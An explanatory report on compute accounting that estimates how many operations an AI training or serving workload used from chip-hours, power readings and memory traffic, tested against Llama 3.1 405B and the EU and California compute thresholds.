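# Estimating the compute used by one AI workload from power, memory traffic, network traffic and other partial measurements

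## What compute accounting measures, and the limit set by chip-hours

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer or a whole cluster of computers has performed, often without knowing what the operations were for. An operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation) is one multiplication or one addition, so a multiply-add, the basic step of AI arithmetic, counts as two. A workload is the job the operations carry out, such as training a model or serving a finished one to its users. No outside instrument shows how many operations a workload used, but an outsider can learn how long a customer had the chips, how much electricity the chips drew, and how many bytes crossed their memory and network links. Each of these measurements limits the possible number of operations in a different way. Chip-hours are the crudest of these signals and the easiest to get, since cloud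 companies already bill by them.

### Legal thresholds and reported figures

Some legal obligations depend on how much compute was used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

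The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that level (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold may not last. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The United States temporarily had a federal reporting rule with a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, under Executive Order 14110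 of 2023.

Regulators mostly get compute estimates from developers. EU rules require providers to record how they made their estimate, and the annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) offers a hardware-based approach, which starts from the chips, and an architecture-based one, which starts from the model's structure. For language models, the usual architecture-based rule is six operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses two of these operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses four. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent training run, uses this rule but counts only the parameters active for each token.

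Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta reports. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the number of tokens is known only from Meta's report. A verifier, the party checking what an operator did, would like a compute figure that does not rely on the operator's own description of the job.

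### Chips, servers and number formats

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, most often a graphics processor (GPU). Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each server in that cluster holds eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. A fast connection called NVLink joins the eight GPUs, and a network running at 400 gigabits per second joins the GPUs of different servers. Each H100 also has 80 gigabytes of main memory, separate from its arithmetic units. Those units perform no operations while they wait for data to arrive from that memory or from another chip.

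A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is the type of number and how many bits represent it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks of the A100, the H100's predecessor. They are 19.5 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores, 312 on 16-bit numbers in its matrix units, and 624 on 8-bit integers. For the H100, NVIDIA gives 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 1,979 in the 8-bit format FP8. These are dense peaks, meaning they apply to ordinary matrices. Vendors also advertise higher peaks for matrices in which a fixed share of the entries are zeros that the hardware skips.

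### Theoretical and empirical budgets

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues introduced compute accounting as a job for cloud companies, or "compute providers". Executive Order 14110 was then new, and they wanted providers to be able to check whether a customer had crossed its compute threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) traces consistent uses of the term back to 2020 and gives it a more demanding sense, in which the verifier also confirms that declared uses explain most of the total compute. Heim and colleagues ask only for the total. They keep it separate from workload classification, which tries to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) or from non-AI work. A total is useful even where classification fails, because if everything a customer ran adds up to less than the threshold, no single training run can have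 exceeded it.

They describe two ways to estimate a workload's compute. A theoretical budget uses billing records to multiply the speed of a customer's hardware by the time the customer had it. An empirical budget uses measurements taken while the hardware runs. With privileged access to the server, a provider can read the chips' counters of executed instructions, the flow of data to and from each chip's memory, and the traffic between chips. Without that access, it can still measure power and the traffic between servers. Their interviews with six commercial providers suggested that providers already have much of this information because they use it to maintain and optimize their services. Customers can hardly alter billing data, but a customer who accepts some loss of performance can change a workload to make the other measurements misleading.

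Heim and colleagues define the theoretical budget in one place as throughput times time, but in another they also multiply by an assumed average utilization, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Peak speed times time is a ceiling. Multiplying it by an assumed utilization, such as 40%, turns it into a guess at the actual amount, which may be too high or too low. They recommend the theoretical budget as an "upper limit", but only the version without assumed utilization is one.

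### Two inequalities

The relation between the quantities is a short chain:

operations of one workload ≤ operations executed ≤ capacity limit

The capacity limit is the peak rate of each chip multiplied by the time it was available, summed over all the chips. Executed operations fall below the limit whenever chips sit idle or wait for data. The operations of one workload fall below the executed total because the same chips may have run other jobs, or may have repeated work after a crash. (Which operations a legal rule counts towards a model is a separate matter.)

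The chain holds only if the measurements cover every chip that the workload used. If a developer splits a training run between two cloud companies, each company sees only part of the compute. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer with enough chips to reach a threshold quickly deserves attention even if it stops early. The executive order set such a rate threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the 16-bit peak of 100,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues also suggest monitoring the data that enters and leaves a cluster for signs that machines elsewhere took part in the same run.

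Heim and colleagues mainly claim that most of the empirical signals give limited insight alone and more in combination, but that the combined result is still an upper bound, because nobody can know that every operation contributed to a given workload. This reasoning supports only the left-hand inequality, since a correct count of executed operations is an upper bound on every workload among them. An estimate of that count, such as one inferred from electricity use, can be too low, in which case it is not a reliable upper bound. Whether a combined figure is an upper bound therefore depends on how the verifier converted each signal into operations, and Heim and colleagues give no formula for that conversion.

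### The capacity limit for Llama 3.1 405B

The model card for the Llama 3.1 family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, puts the training time of the 405B model at 30.84 million H100-hours. The capacity limit follows directly:

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² operations per second ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Meta's reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 35% of that. As a check on the hours, 16,384 chips would take about 78 days to accumulate them.

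The chip-hour limit cannot settle whether the model crossed either legal threshold. Meta's own figure is well under California's 10²⁶, but the chip-hours allow for slightly more than 10²⁶, so a verifier who had only the chip-hours could not rule out a crossing. Nor could the verifier show that the model passed the EU's 10²⁵, since idle chips accumulate hours too. A verifier who saw only the total for the whole account would have an even looser limit. Meta used 39.3 million H100-hours on the three models of the family together, and the limit for that total is 1.4 × 10²⁶.

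Chip-hours do settle the question at small scale. Reaching 10²⁶ operations at the 16-bit peak takes at least 28 million H100-hours, and reaching 10²⁵ takes 2.8 million. A customer with fewer hours than one of these minimums cannot have reached the corresponding total, provided the work ran in a 16-bit format. If the verifier does not know the format, the safe assumption is the 8-bit peak, which halves both minimums and doubles the limit for the Llama run to 2.2 × 10²⁶.

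Heim and colleagues say in a footnote that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The same arithmetic shows that this number is too high. An H100 running at 34% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 38,000 chips. It would need 60,000 if utilization were about 22%, or if the peak were about 630 TFLOP/s.

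### Is the published peak a ceiling?

Large data-centre chips seem to fall short of their published peak in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most that an H100 achieves in matrix multiplication, about 80% of the advertised figure. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that one very large matrix multiplication on another NVIDIA chip, the L40S, reached about 270 of the advertised 362 TFLOP/s.

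An operator with better software or cooler chips might exceed the highest rate measured so far, so a capacity limit based on that rate could be too low. For Llama 3.1 405B, using the measured rate would lower the limit to 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the billed chip-hours alone would then be enough to place the model below California's threshold. Chips can also exceed their published peak. The *LLMQ* tests found two consumer GPUs that did, the RTX 4090 by about 3% and the 5060 Ti by up to 8%, probably because manufacturers calculate peaks from a nominal clock speed and some chips run faster. A careful verifier would test the chip model and add a margin, or would set a maximum clock speed for the operator and confirm that the chips stay within it.

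### What utilization readings record

To estimate the operations executed from the capacity limit, a verifier needs to know what fraction of that capacity the chips used. Several quantities are called utilization. The most common is the "GPU utilization" percentage in NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which measures the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip and does not count operations. A program that runs without pause produces a reading of 100% even if it occupies only one of an H100's 132 processing blocks, or only moves data. Some of the activity in large training runs is data movement of this kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions that the library that passes data between GPUs itself uses GPU cycles.

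Heim and colleagues describe several ways to estimate an empirical compute budget, one of which is to add up core utilization and time in use for all the accelerators and multiply by peak capacity. If a "busy" percentage is used in place of core utilization, the result is usually close to the capacity limit. A well-run training job keeps its chips busy nearly all the time, so the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would be close to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, almost three times what Meta reports. The busy percentage is still of some use for setting an upper limit. A chip performs no operations when no program is running, so busy time multiplied by the peak gives a tighter limit than rented time multiplied by the peak. The difference could be considerable for a customer who leaves machines idle at night.

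Performance counters come much closer to measuring operations directly. They are registers on the chip that go up by one each time a particular event occurs, such as an instruction being issued. An instruction of a given type does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the count can be converted into operations. For example, an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix performs 2,048 multiply-adds, or 4,096 operations.

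*TokenJoule* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, shows how well the counters can work under good conditions. It used them to measure memory traffic and issued matrix operations in 151 training and inference runs on A100 and H100 GPUs, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Predictions from a model of each workload differed from the counter readings by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. Those averages combine bytes and operations, so they do not show how closely the predictions matched the readings for operations alone. The readings also came from a profiler that replays whole steps of the workload, which is a laboratory procedure rather than a way to meter a production cluster for months. Even accurate counters are on a chip that the operator controls, which is why Kimpson and colleagues look for measurements outside the chip.

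### Recomputed operations

Even a perfect count of the operations a chip performs would usually differ from the developer's own figure, because the two include different operations. During training, the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them, a technique called activation checkpointing. The repeated operations use chip time and electricity like any others, but the rule of six operations per parameter per token excludes them.

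Engineers distinguish model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which counts each required operation once, from hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which also counts repeated operations. A run that recomputes the entire forward pass executes eight operations per parameter per token instead of the required six, a third more. Actual runs often recompute less. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 accelerators with an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%, so the chips executed about 25% more operations than the model required. Measurements from a power meter or an instruction counter would include the repeated operations.

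This complication is mostly absent for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta ran the standard stage of pre-training, on sequences of 8,000 tokens, without activation checkpointing. Meta reports an MFU of 38–43%, depending on the configuration, which is a little higher than the 35% calculated from the chip-hours. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, the rate Meta gives for the standard stage on 16,384 GPUs, the reported operations would take 26.4 million GPU-hours, about 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists. Interruptions probably explain part of the difference (Meta attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs alone), and the hours on the card may include work other than pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar loss, from an MFU of 21% in steady operation to 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

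### From a ceiling to an estimate

A verifier who has the chip-hours but no measurements from inside the machines can use a utilization figure from comparable runs. The choice matters because published figures differ by more than a factor of two. Beam's 21% was on NVIDIA B300 chips, which are newer and much faster than the H100. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% utilization, or 558 TFLOP/s per chip, in a small run on 128 H100s. The table applies a range of rates to the 30.84 million chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B.

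| Assumed rate per H100 | TFLOP/s | Operations in 30.84 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Published 8-bit peak | 1,979 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Published 16-bit peak | 989 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Highest cited rate for matrix multiplication | 794.5 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Rate in *Deep Ignorance* | 558 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta's rate on 16,384 GPUs | 400 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Average implied by Meta's reported total | 342 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
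| 21% of the 16-bit peak, as in Beam | 208 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

Every rate that a developer has reported from an actual training run puts the model between the EU's threshold and California's. This is a reasonable best estimate and agrees with what Meta says. It would be unreliable for an operator with something to hide, because that operator could have run the chips harder than its peers do, or in an 8-bit format, and received the same bill.

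## Estimating operations from power

A chip usually draws more power the harder it runs, because switching transistors takes energy. A chip that multiplies matrices continuously draws several times the power of an idle one, and a meter on the power feed records the difference. To convert the reading into a number of operations, a verifier has to know how much energy each operation used and how much of the power went to something else, both of which vary a great deal.

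### The power model

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as a straight line:

power = energy per operation × operation rate + overhead power

Overhead power is what the equipment draws for anything other than arithmetic and data movement, including idle draw and cooling. Engineers usually state energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs one trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses 1 W for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes much the same conversion for a whole period, multiplying the power at each moment by the chip's efficiency (operations per unit of energy) and adding up the results.

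The energy per operation follows from how digital circuits work. A circuit stores a little charge when it represents a 1 and releases it when it switches to a 0. Its capacitance is the amount of charge it holds per volt. The standard formula for a chip's power is

power = α × C × V² × f + static power

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, or cycles per second. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that switches in a given cycle. Static power flows whether or not the chip computes, so it counts as overhead. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, its operation rate is N × f. Dividing the switching power by that rate gives

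energy per operation = (α × C × V² × f) ÷ (N × f) = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

The clock frequency cancels because a faster clock raises the switching power and the operation rate in the same proportion. At a fixed voltage, a job run at half the clock speed draws half the switching power for twice as long, so it uses the same switching energy. But chips need more voltage to run at higher clock speeds, so frequency still affects the energy through V². *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured voltage against clock speed on several recent NVIDIA chips and found that voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum.

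Kimpson and colleagues tested whether power rises linearly with operation rate on an A100, using ten sizes of matrix multiplication whose operation rates differed by a factor of 60 or more. The relationship was almost linear for the sizes limited by arithmetic rather than memory (R² = 0.99), but the fit was much looser when they included the other sizes. Each kind of workload uses a different amount of energy per operation, so each has its own line relating power to operation rate.

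### What changes the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much the energy per operation can vary by repeatedly multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, a number fixed by the size of the matrices, so any change in the energy per multiplication is a change in the energy per operation. They measured all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of data values, using 240 windows of about 1.5 seconds each.

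| Factor | Settings | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit numbers down to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | All zeros up to patterns that flip every bit | 1.88 |
| Data location | On-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Not varied; assumed to range ±10% | About 1.5 |

Each measured ratio is the median across groups of runs that differed only in that factor. Of all the combinations, 8-bit zeros used the least energy, 0.786 pJ per operation, and 32-bit numbers with bit-flipping patterns used the most, 19.5 pJ. This 25-fold range is close to the 26.5 obtained by multiplying the three measured ratios.

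Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation because wider numbers need larger circuits. On the A100, the 32-bit format also runs on the general-purpose cores instead of the matrix units, which probably explains much of the factor of 13.5. A verifier who knows that a job ran in a 16-bit format can rule out most of the range, because the 16-bit runs used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation.

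Power draw also depends on number format in newer chips. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports power readings of 16.75 W in a 4-bit format, over 39 W in a 6-bit format and about 46 W in 8-bit formats on a consumer chip. Formats also differ in speed, so these readings do not give the energy per operation. In addition, a chip may compute in a different format from the one named. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares the native 32-bit method of multiplying 32-bit matrices on NVIDIA's GB200 with a method that splits each number into 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces on the matrix units. The second method executes nine 16-bit multiplications in place of each 32-bit one. It draws more power but takes less than half as long, and for all but small matrices it is about 40% more energy-efficient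 on average.

Data values affect energy use because a circuit spends energy when its bits change. When the inputs are all zeros, hardly anything switches. At the other extreme, Kimpson and colleagues arranged two opposite bit patterns in a checkerboard, so that each input differed from the one before it in every bit. Ordinary random numbers used nearly as much energy as the checkerboard. Real work in a 16-bit format is therefore likely to fall towards the top of the 1.10–2.19 pJ range, and an operator would have to choose unusually repetitive data to reach the bottom. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported an effect of similar size: the A100's power varied by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed.

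The 4% effect of data location is specific to this job. Kimpson and colleagues either reused one set of matrices, which mostly stayed in the chip's 40-megabyte cache, or rotated through eight sets, so the chip had to fetch them from main memory each time. A large matrix multiplication performs many operations on every number it fetches, so moving data uses only a small share of the energy. That share would be much larger in a job that does little arithmetic per byte.

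The voltage factor is the least well supported entry in the table. Kimpson and colleagues did not have permission to set the clock speed on their machine, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. They took the factor of 1.5 from the general rule that voltage varies by about 10% either way, which gives (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5. An operator who controls the clock could therefore widen the measured ranges, perhaps from a factor of two to a factor of three for 16-bit work.

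### From a power reading to a range of operations

The estimate also requires measuring the chip's idle power. Kimpson and colleagues recorded it in five idle states, with five windows in each. The lowest reading, 62.9 W, came from a cold chip that no program had yet opened. The highest, 96.2 W, came immediately after a heavy job, and power fell to 76.5 W over the next few windows. So the overhead depends on what the chip was doing shortly before, and a meter does not show which idle state it is in.

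Estimates of energy per operation can include overhead or exclude it, and mixing the two produces errors. The figures of 0.786 to 19.5 pJ include overhead because they come from dividing all the energy used in a window by the operations performed in it. The alternative is to measure only the energy added by each extra operation. In a separate experiment, Kimpson and colleagues filled 30% of a 10-second window with a constant 16-bit job, added varying numbers of extra multiplications, and let the chip idle for the remaining time. Each extra operation on zeros added 0.77 pJ at 16 bits and 0.53 pJ at 8 bits. Dividing total energy by total operations gives 0.39 and 0.26 pJ more for the same multiplications, so overhead makes up about a third of the total energy per operation in those cases.

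As an illustration, suppose that an A100 draws a steady 300 W and that the verifier uses the total costs, with no separate subtraction for overhead:

| What the verifier knows | Energy per operation | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| The work is in a 16-bit format | 1.10–2.19 pJ | 137–273 |
| Nothing about the format | 0.786–19.5 pJ | 15–382 |

Subtracting 80 W of overhead first would count it twice and lower the 16-bit maximum from 273 to 200 trillion operations per second. But the subtraction is necessary when dividing by the additional energy per operation. For 16-bit zeros, subtracting 62.9 to 96.2 W from the reading and dividing by 0.77 pJ gives 265 to 308 trillion, which is consistent with the 273 trillion in the table.

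The figures for total energy per operation apply only to a chip that is busy all the time, because Kimpson and colleagues measured them on busy chips. An idle chip drawing 80 W performs no operations, but dividing 80 W by the total energy per 16-bit operation gives 37 to 73 trillion operations per second. For a lightly used cluster, the verifier gets a better estimate by estimating the overhead power and subtracting it.

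The upper ends of both ranges are also somewhat unrealistic. They are below the A100's published peaks but above the fastest rates Kimpson and colleagues achieved on it, which were 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit. With data that took so little energy to process, their programs would have reached top speed before the chip drew 300 W.

Real models may also use more energy per operation than isolated matrix multiplication. Kimpson and colleagues tested one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted to 8-bit numbers and running on real text. Each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another, about five or six times the figure for 8-bit zeros. At those rates, a 300 W reading corresponds to only 63 to 93 trillion operations per second after subtracting the overhead. A verifier who calibrated the meter on matrix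 multiplication alone could overestimate a running model's operations several times over.

### Why one power trace fits many workloads

A power reading gives only the sum of overhead power and the power used by operations. The latter is the energy per operation multiplied by the operation rate, and both are unknown. A chip that performs 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second draws the same 300 W as one that performs 382 trillion 8-bit operations per second, because each 8-bit operation uses less energy. If both jobs run steadily for an hour, their power traces are identical, so neither averaging nor better metering can distinguish them. Kimpson and colleagues use this ambiguity to bound how much undeclared work a meter could miss.

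Nor does a detailed trace necessarily help. If the energy per operation and the overhead can vary freely from one moment to the next, the ups and downs of the trace carry no information about the total number of operations beyond the total energy. Actual chips are less free than that, since their clocks and power change according to built-in rules, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled those rules could learn more. (The pattern over time may also reveal what type of work ran.)

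*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that ambiguous measurements might leave the verifier with a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model in a certain configuration and another if it was running one. The operator would then account for the chip's time by producing the results of one of those options. The verifier could shorten the menu by assuming that operators try to get the most speed out of their power and cooling, since wasted electricity costs them money. That is a fair assumption for an ordinary company, but some honest customers give up throughput for faster responses, and a dishonest operator might accept inefficiency to hide something.

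### Chips at their power limit

Under heavy workloads, the power reading often barely changes. Liu and Mo's group ran matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B200 with a 1,000 W power limit, and on the H100 NVL, a lower-power version of the H100, with a 400 W limit. When a program would exceed the limit, the chip's firmware lowers the clock speed and voltage until the power is within it. Any sufficiently demanding program on a B200 therefore gives a reading of about 1,000 W, and such programs differ in speed instead.

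In one comparison, Liu and colleagues multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in an 8-bit format, using several versions of their program and the best version in NVIDIA's library. Each multiplication used 381 to 403 millijoules, or 0.35 to 0.37 pJ per operation. The most energy-efficient version was 5% faster than NVIDIA's at the same power, although it needed slightly more clock cycles. It moved less data, which saved energy and so let the chip run at a higher clock speed.

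These energies per operation are less than half the lowest total that Kimpson and colleagues measured on the A100, even though the A100 was multiplying zeros and the B200 ordinary random numbers. A verifier who applied the A100's range to a B200 would underestimate both the minimum and the maximum number of operations. Each new chip generation therefore needs its own calibration. Differences within a generation are smaller but not negligible. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%, while Liu and colleagues report that their more detailed model needs new coefficients for each individual card.

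With good calibration, the conversion can be fairly accurate. On the B200, Liu and colleagues predicted the energy of their test programs from a single fixed energy per operation, with an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. Their full model, which accounts for the changing voltage and for data movement inside the chip, reduced the average error to 0.7%, but it needs counts from inside the chip, which a verifier with only a power meter does not have. All of the test programs were of a few known types, with normally distributed input values. The 25-fold range on the A100 is much wider because it covers everything an operator might choose to run.

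Timing also affects calibration. For the first few hundred milliseconds after a jump from idle to full load, the B200 drew up to about 1,100 W and ran programs 13–21% faster than it could sustain. A calibration based on short tests would therefore give inaccurate estimates for a training run lasting weeks. Temperature has some effect on throughput even in steady operation. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

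That training run also shows how little an energy total adds if the energy per operation is uncertain. If Meta's H100s had all drawn their 700 W power limit for the full 30.84 million chip-hours, they would have used 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 22 gigawatt-hours. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy that language models use, assumes, rather than measures, 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit operation in the matrix units of an H100-class chip. Dividing the energy by that figure gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is higher than the capacity limit of 1.1 × 10²⁶ from chip-hours alone. Meta's reported operation count implies at most about 2.0 pJ per operation, four times the assumed figure. The difference includes overhead, data movement and time spent waiting, so 0.52 pJ is a poor figure for a best estimate.

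### Power sensors on the chip

The most convenient power reading comes from the GPU board. On most modern NVIDIA cards, the current passes through small resistors of known value, and a sensor calculates the power from the voltage across them, which the operator's software can read. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared these readings with external meters and tested more than 70 GPUs in all. NVIDIA gave the accuracy as ±5 W, but the measured error was ±5%, or roughly 30 W on a chip drawing 700 W.

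They also found that the sensors in the A100 and H100 measure power during only a quarter of the running time. On the A100, the sensor averages the power over 25 milliseconds out of every 100. In one test, the reported power for the same program ranged from 80 to 200 W, depending on which parts of it ran while the sensor was measuring.

Averaging also causes errors on other hardware. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of AMD GPUs, found errors of 80% for a matrix multiplication much shorter than the sensor's one-millisecond averaging window, and 20% for one longer than the window. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, reports that researchers often have to run programs far longer than they otherwise would to get usable readings.

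Gaps in sampling matter less for compute accounting than for studying short programs. Over months of operation, the active sampling periods should capture a representative sample of the work, unless the operator deliberately schedules heavy computation between them. A 5% calibration error, however, can persist for as long as the card is in use, though it is small compared with the factor of two that data values introduce in 16-bit work.

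A bigger weakness is that the operator controls the sensor, just as it controls the performance counters. Yang and colleagues mention that computer enthusiasts short-circuit the measuring resistors so that a card reports less power than it draws and can run beyond its normal limit. A dishonest operator could do the same, so the on-chip energy counter that Kimpson and colleagues used in the laboratory would not be enough for a real verifier.

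### Meters on servers and buildings

Measuring each chip's power from the outside is difficult. A large cluster has thousands of chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that fitting a device between every chip and its power supply may require changing the server's design. A meter on the unit that distributes power to each server is much easier to install and inspect, but its reading also includes the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment, as well as losses in the power supplies. The verifier has to estimate their share.

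To estimate the peak power of an AI cluster, the research group Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 1.82 to account for the other server components, network switches and storage. It bases this figure on NVIDIA's specifications for a server with eight H100s. It then multiplies the result by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power, including cooling and other building systems, to the power of the computing equipment. Specialized AI data centres in the United States had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centres.

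In a cluster of 16,384 H100s at 700 W each, the chips draw 11.5 MW. The first multiplier raises that to 20.9 MW, and a PUE of 1.14 raises it to 23.8 MW, so slightly less than half of the building's power would reach the chips.

A verifier with a building-level meter has to do this calculation in reverse, and the multipliers are less suitable for that. The 1.82 multiplier comes from maximum ratings, and components do not all reach their maximum at once. If the chips run near their limit while the processors and fans do not, dividing by 1.82 underestimates the chips' energy use and therefore the number of operations. The PUE is an average over many sites and a whole year, but cooling needs change with the weather and the load.

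A few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, but they record only the electricity that passes through them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking that the measured power is plausible given the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. Even if the meters capture everything, the multipliers leave a sizeable error. Suppose the building that houses the 16,384 H100s draws 20 MW. The chips average 588 W each if the PUE is 1.14 and 469 W if it is 1.43, so using the higher PUE lowers the estimate of the chips' energy by a fifth. The verifier must still assume a value for the energy per operation.

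## Estimating operations from memory traffic

Memory traffic is the number of bytes that move between an accelerator and its main memory. A chip that does a lot of arithmetic usually needs a lot of data, so the traffic says something about the operations. As with power, the verifier needs a ratio to convert one into the other. Here the ratio is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs per byte of memory traffic:

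operations = bytes moved × arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity varies far more than energy per operation, which varied 25-fold in Kimpson and colleagues' A100 tests. A chip performs about one operation per byte of memory traffic when generating an answer for a single user, but can perform thousands when multiplying large matrices. The ratio has no upper limit for work whose data never leave the chip.

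### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave a simple formula for how intensity limits the speed of a program:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the maximum number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula gives a sloped line that rises to a flat ceiling, like the outline of a roof. The two meet at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A program with an intensity below the ridge point spends part of its time waiting for data, however well written it is.

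Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity" because earlier writers had used "arithmetic intensity" for traffic between the processor and its cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. They counted only the bytes that pass between the cache and main memory, and most work on AI chips now uses "arithmetic intensity" to mean the same thing. A value that the chip fetches once from main memory and reuses a hundred times from its cache therefore counts once.

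One of their test machines, a two-core AMD Opteron, had a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second and a bandwidth of 15 GB/s, so its ridge point was about one operation per byte. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and NVIDIA's datasheet gives its bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. A workload that does 10 operations per byte can reach at most 33.5 TFLOP/s on an H100, or 3% of the chip's peak.

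A verifier can use the same formula with the measured traffic in place of the maximum bandwidth. If the assumed intensity is typical of the work, the result is a best estimate. It is an upper bound only if the assumed intensity is the highest the work could have had.

### Why generating text takes so much traffic

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk operations. In a 16-bit format, each number occupies two bytes, so a chip that reads every input once and writes every result once moves 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes. For two square matrices with n rows each, the intensity is n ÷ 3 operations per byte, or about 2,700 for n = 8,192. If the first matrix has only one row, the intensity drops to about one operation per byte, because the chip uses each number in the second matrix for only one multiply-add.

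Language models do both kinds of multiplication. In *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, Kundu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that training uses large, nearly square matrices because the chip processes many tokens together. The same is true when a model reads a user's prompt. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before, so the matrices become long and thin. Memory access then takes most of the time.

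Llama 3.1 405B serving one user illustrates the low end of operations per byte. Its parameters take up 810 GB in a 16-bit format, spread over several chips. To produce each token, the chips read all 810 GB and perform about 810 billion operations, or about one operation per byte. Even at full memory bandwidth, each H100 would reach only 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of a percent of its peak.

Companies that serve models raise the intensity by answering many requests together, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each request. With 64 requests, the intensity approaches 64 operations per byte but stays below it, because the chip must also read each request's stored data about earlier tokens. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) gives indirect evidence of the effect of batching. It reports that raising the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 cut the energy per output token by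 a factor of 17 to 72, although the arithmetic needed for each token hardly changes. A verifier therefore needs to know how many requests the chips handled at once to infer a serving cluster's arithmetic from its memory traffic.

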